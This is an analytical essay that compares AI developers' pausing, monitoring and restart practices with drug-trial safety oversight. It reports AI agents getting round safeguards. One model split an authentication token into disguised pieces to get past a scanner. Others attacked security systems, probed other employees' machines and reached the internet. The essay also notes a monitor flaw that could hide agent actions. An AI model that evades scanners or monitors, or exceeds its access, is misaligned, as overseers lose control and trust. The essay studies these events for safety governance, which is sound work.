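In many large drug trials, a data and safety monitoring board reviews the results as they come in. Its members are doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The board usually makes recommendations to the trial's sponsor, which makes the final decision. But a sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would have to justify its decision to an ethics committee and a regulator, either of which can intervene. Small Phase I trials often use a committee of investigators and the sponsor's own staff instead, so oversight is less independent in the trials that most resemble loosening an AI agent's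 conservatism.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up a similar review process. A Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But the advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, who judge their own company's product.

OpenAI has one stopping rule that a trial statistician would recognize. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a stop, but it may be slow. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out after the monitor detects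 something, so an agent could continue for an hour, which is as long as the NanoGPT model needed to find its way out.

Each company still decides for itself whether to halt a whole training programme. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two companies may have faced different risks, but no outside body could compare them.

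Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They think the moral judgement should depend on what society finds acceptable, and that safety engineers and their managers should not make it alone. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would place independent assessors inside AI companies and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). The regulator's role would then be much closer to the FDA's in drug trials.

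Reviewers without such powers can find problems but can't halt work until they are fixed. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the two groups had not verified this.

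### When evidence carries over to a new version

Drugs change too, as when a manufacturer replaces a capsule with a tablet. The manufacturer usually gives both forms to a few dozen volunteers and compares the concentrations of the drug in their blood. If the ratio between the two forms is reliably between 80 and 125 per cent, regulators generally accept the capsule's safety record for the tablet. For a new population, such as children or people with damaged livers, investigators run a new study and often start at a lower dose. Much of the earlier evidence still applies because the active molecule is the same and its effects depend largely on its concentration.

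AI developers have no equivalent of blood concentration to compare. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, while the long-horizon model often kept trying. The earlier models' good record in the same kind of sandbox was therefore a poor guide to the new model's behavior.

A new version can also be much better behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests. Its successor, Astra, never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, and 100 tests with no attempts would only show that the rate was below about 3 per cent under those conditions. OpenAI later cautioned in its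 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Developers can change an agent without retraining it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and the other systems it interacts with. If the company gives its server agent an email account, the agent can ask an employee to delete something that the agent itself has no permission to delete. The earlier test runs never included that route, even though the model is the same.

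Evidence about how often the engineers cause harm still applies after the company replaces the scoring model, because a quantilizer's 1/q cap doesn't depend on how the agent ranks the engineers' actions. If the engineers cause harm in 1 run in 10,000, an ideal quantilizer at q = 0.2 causes harm in at most 5 in 10,000 with either scoring model. The agent's own incident-free runs at q = 0.5 don't carry over in this way, because the step bound requires a fixed ranking.

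For other agents, the company could try to cap the difference between versions. Suppose no course of action is more than c times as likely under the new version as under the old one. Each quiet run of the old version then counts as 1/c of a run of the new one, so with c = 3, 30,000 quiet runs of the old version count as 10,000 of the new one. But small differences multiply over a long run. If each of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's output can become 1 per cent more likely, the whole sequence can become about 21,000 times more likely, and the old record provides almost no evidence about the new version.

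So the company should usually expect to test again. At 300 runs per cluster each month, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 100 cluster-months, even if the runs are independent. A company that replaces its model every six months would need about 17 clusters to finish testing one setting before the next replacement.

### An agent can extend its own reach

Patients who take the same dose can get different exposures because their bodies absorb and clear drugs differently. Norris's software package *precautionary* adds checks for this variation to the safety analysis of dose-escalation trials. But a patient can't have more of the drug in their blood than they took.

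An AI agent's equivalent of exposure includes its passwords, network connections and the time it has to work. At the same conservatism setting of q = 0.2, the server agent can do little damage if it only has permission to restart services, but a great deal if it has an administrator's password.

The agent may also gain more access than its operators intended. In one task, OpenAI's long-horizon model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to extract them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

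Persistence also increases exposure. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts gets through in 63 per cent of runs. If the company tests its agent on ten-minute jobs and then assigns it week-long jobs, it has in effect raised the dose without changing q. It should therefore record permissions, running time and blocked attempts alongside the setting, and count a large increase in any of them as a loosening step.

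Limiting access directly may work better than relying on the agent's restraint. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet during training, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI's own agents attacked those services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models with no internet access.

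### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosen restrictions

OpenAI first gave a limited number of its own staff monitored access to the long-horizon model, and paused that access after incidents like the ones above. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session until the user reviews it.

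OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other running machines for no good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A cancer trial would need a written rule, set beforehand, for whether such near-misses count.

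OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often. This sequence of limited access, a pause and a cautious restart looks a lot like dose escalation. But OpenAI's account doesn't state what harm rate would have justified or ruled out the restart. It also doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious incidents. If there had been 2,000 independent sessions without a serious incident, for example, the upper bound would be 0.15 per cent.

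The pause after the Hugging Face incident was larger. OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run for longer while it collected evidence from smaller ones, and restarted the large run on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then, so it did not resume runs strictly in order from small to large.

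OpenAI also tightened some controls before it was certain they were necessary. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It planned to release Astra with more safety checks than it ultimately wanted, then adjust them. The model behaves more conservatively for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, much as a doctor might give a frail patient a smaller dose.

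About three weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI paused again because of the research model that had gained internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the internet blocked. OpenAI said its attacking agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, or that the monitors would notice only after the agent was online. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, and Business Standard's report mentions no test for deciding this.

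According to UA.News, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Smaller-scale research continued. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between generations of models. A fixed wait resembles the observation window in a Phase I trial, but it helps only if someone looks for problems during the wait and the problems appear before it ends.

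### What a trial protocol would add

Before a drug trial starts, the investigators submit a protocol to a regulator and an ethics committee. OpenAI has begun to move toward a similar practice for AI training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

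A company can use a safety case to explain why a restart is reasonable, but a protocol would also commit the company to a specific response if the evidence turns out badly. The table compares OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model with what a protocol might have required.

| Decision | OpenAI's July account | What a protocol might fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Unwanted actions, with severity judged by OpenAI | Any attempt to get round a restriction, whether or not it succeeds |
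| Evidence for restoring access | A small set of replayed situations | The number and variety of test sessions, and the most failures allowed |
| Evidence for loosening further | Several weeks without serious circumvention | A number of sessions, their length and a waiting period for late harm |
| When to pause again | When problems emerge | The number and severity of events that force a pause, and who orders it |
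| When to start again from zero | Not stated | A list of changes to the model, its tools or its permissions |

The main benefit would be to make it harder to reinterpret bad news. Pauses are expensive, so staff who want to resume work have a reason to classify an awkward event as minor. Experts told Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

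One objection is that nobody can write rules for failures they haven't imagined. OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-horizon model's behaviour, and its staff relied on judgement to recognize the problem. Phase I investigators handle unforeseen harms by counting any sufficiently severe side effect that the drug may have caused. A company could similarly count every action outside the agent's authorized scope. When investigators need to change a protocol, they submit an amendment for approval, which leaves a record of what they changed and why.

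A protocol would not make the test runs independent or restore data an agent had destroyed. It would not have given Hugging Face a chance to refuse. The company would still have to decide what harm rate to accept, and if it chose 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 runs without harm.

A voluntary protocol also would not bind the company that wrote it. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules. Until a regulator can enforce the protocol's criteria, an AI company could at least publish them before each restart, so that outsiders would notice if it later relaxed them.
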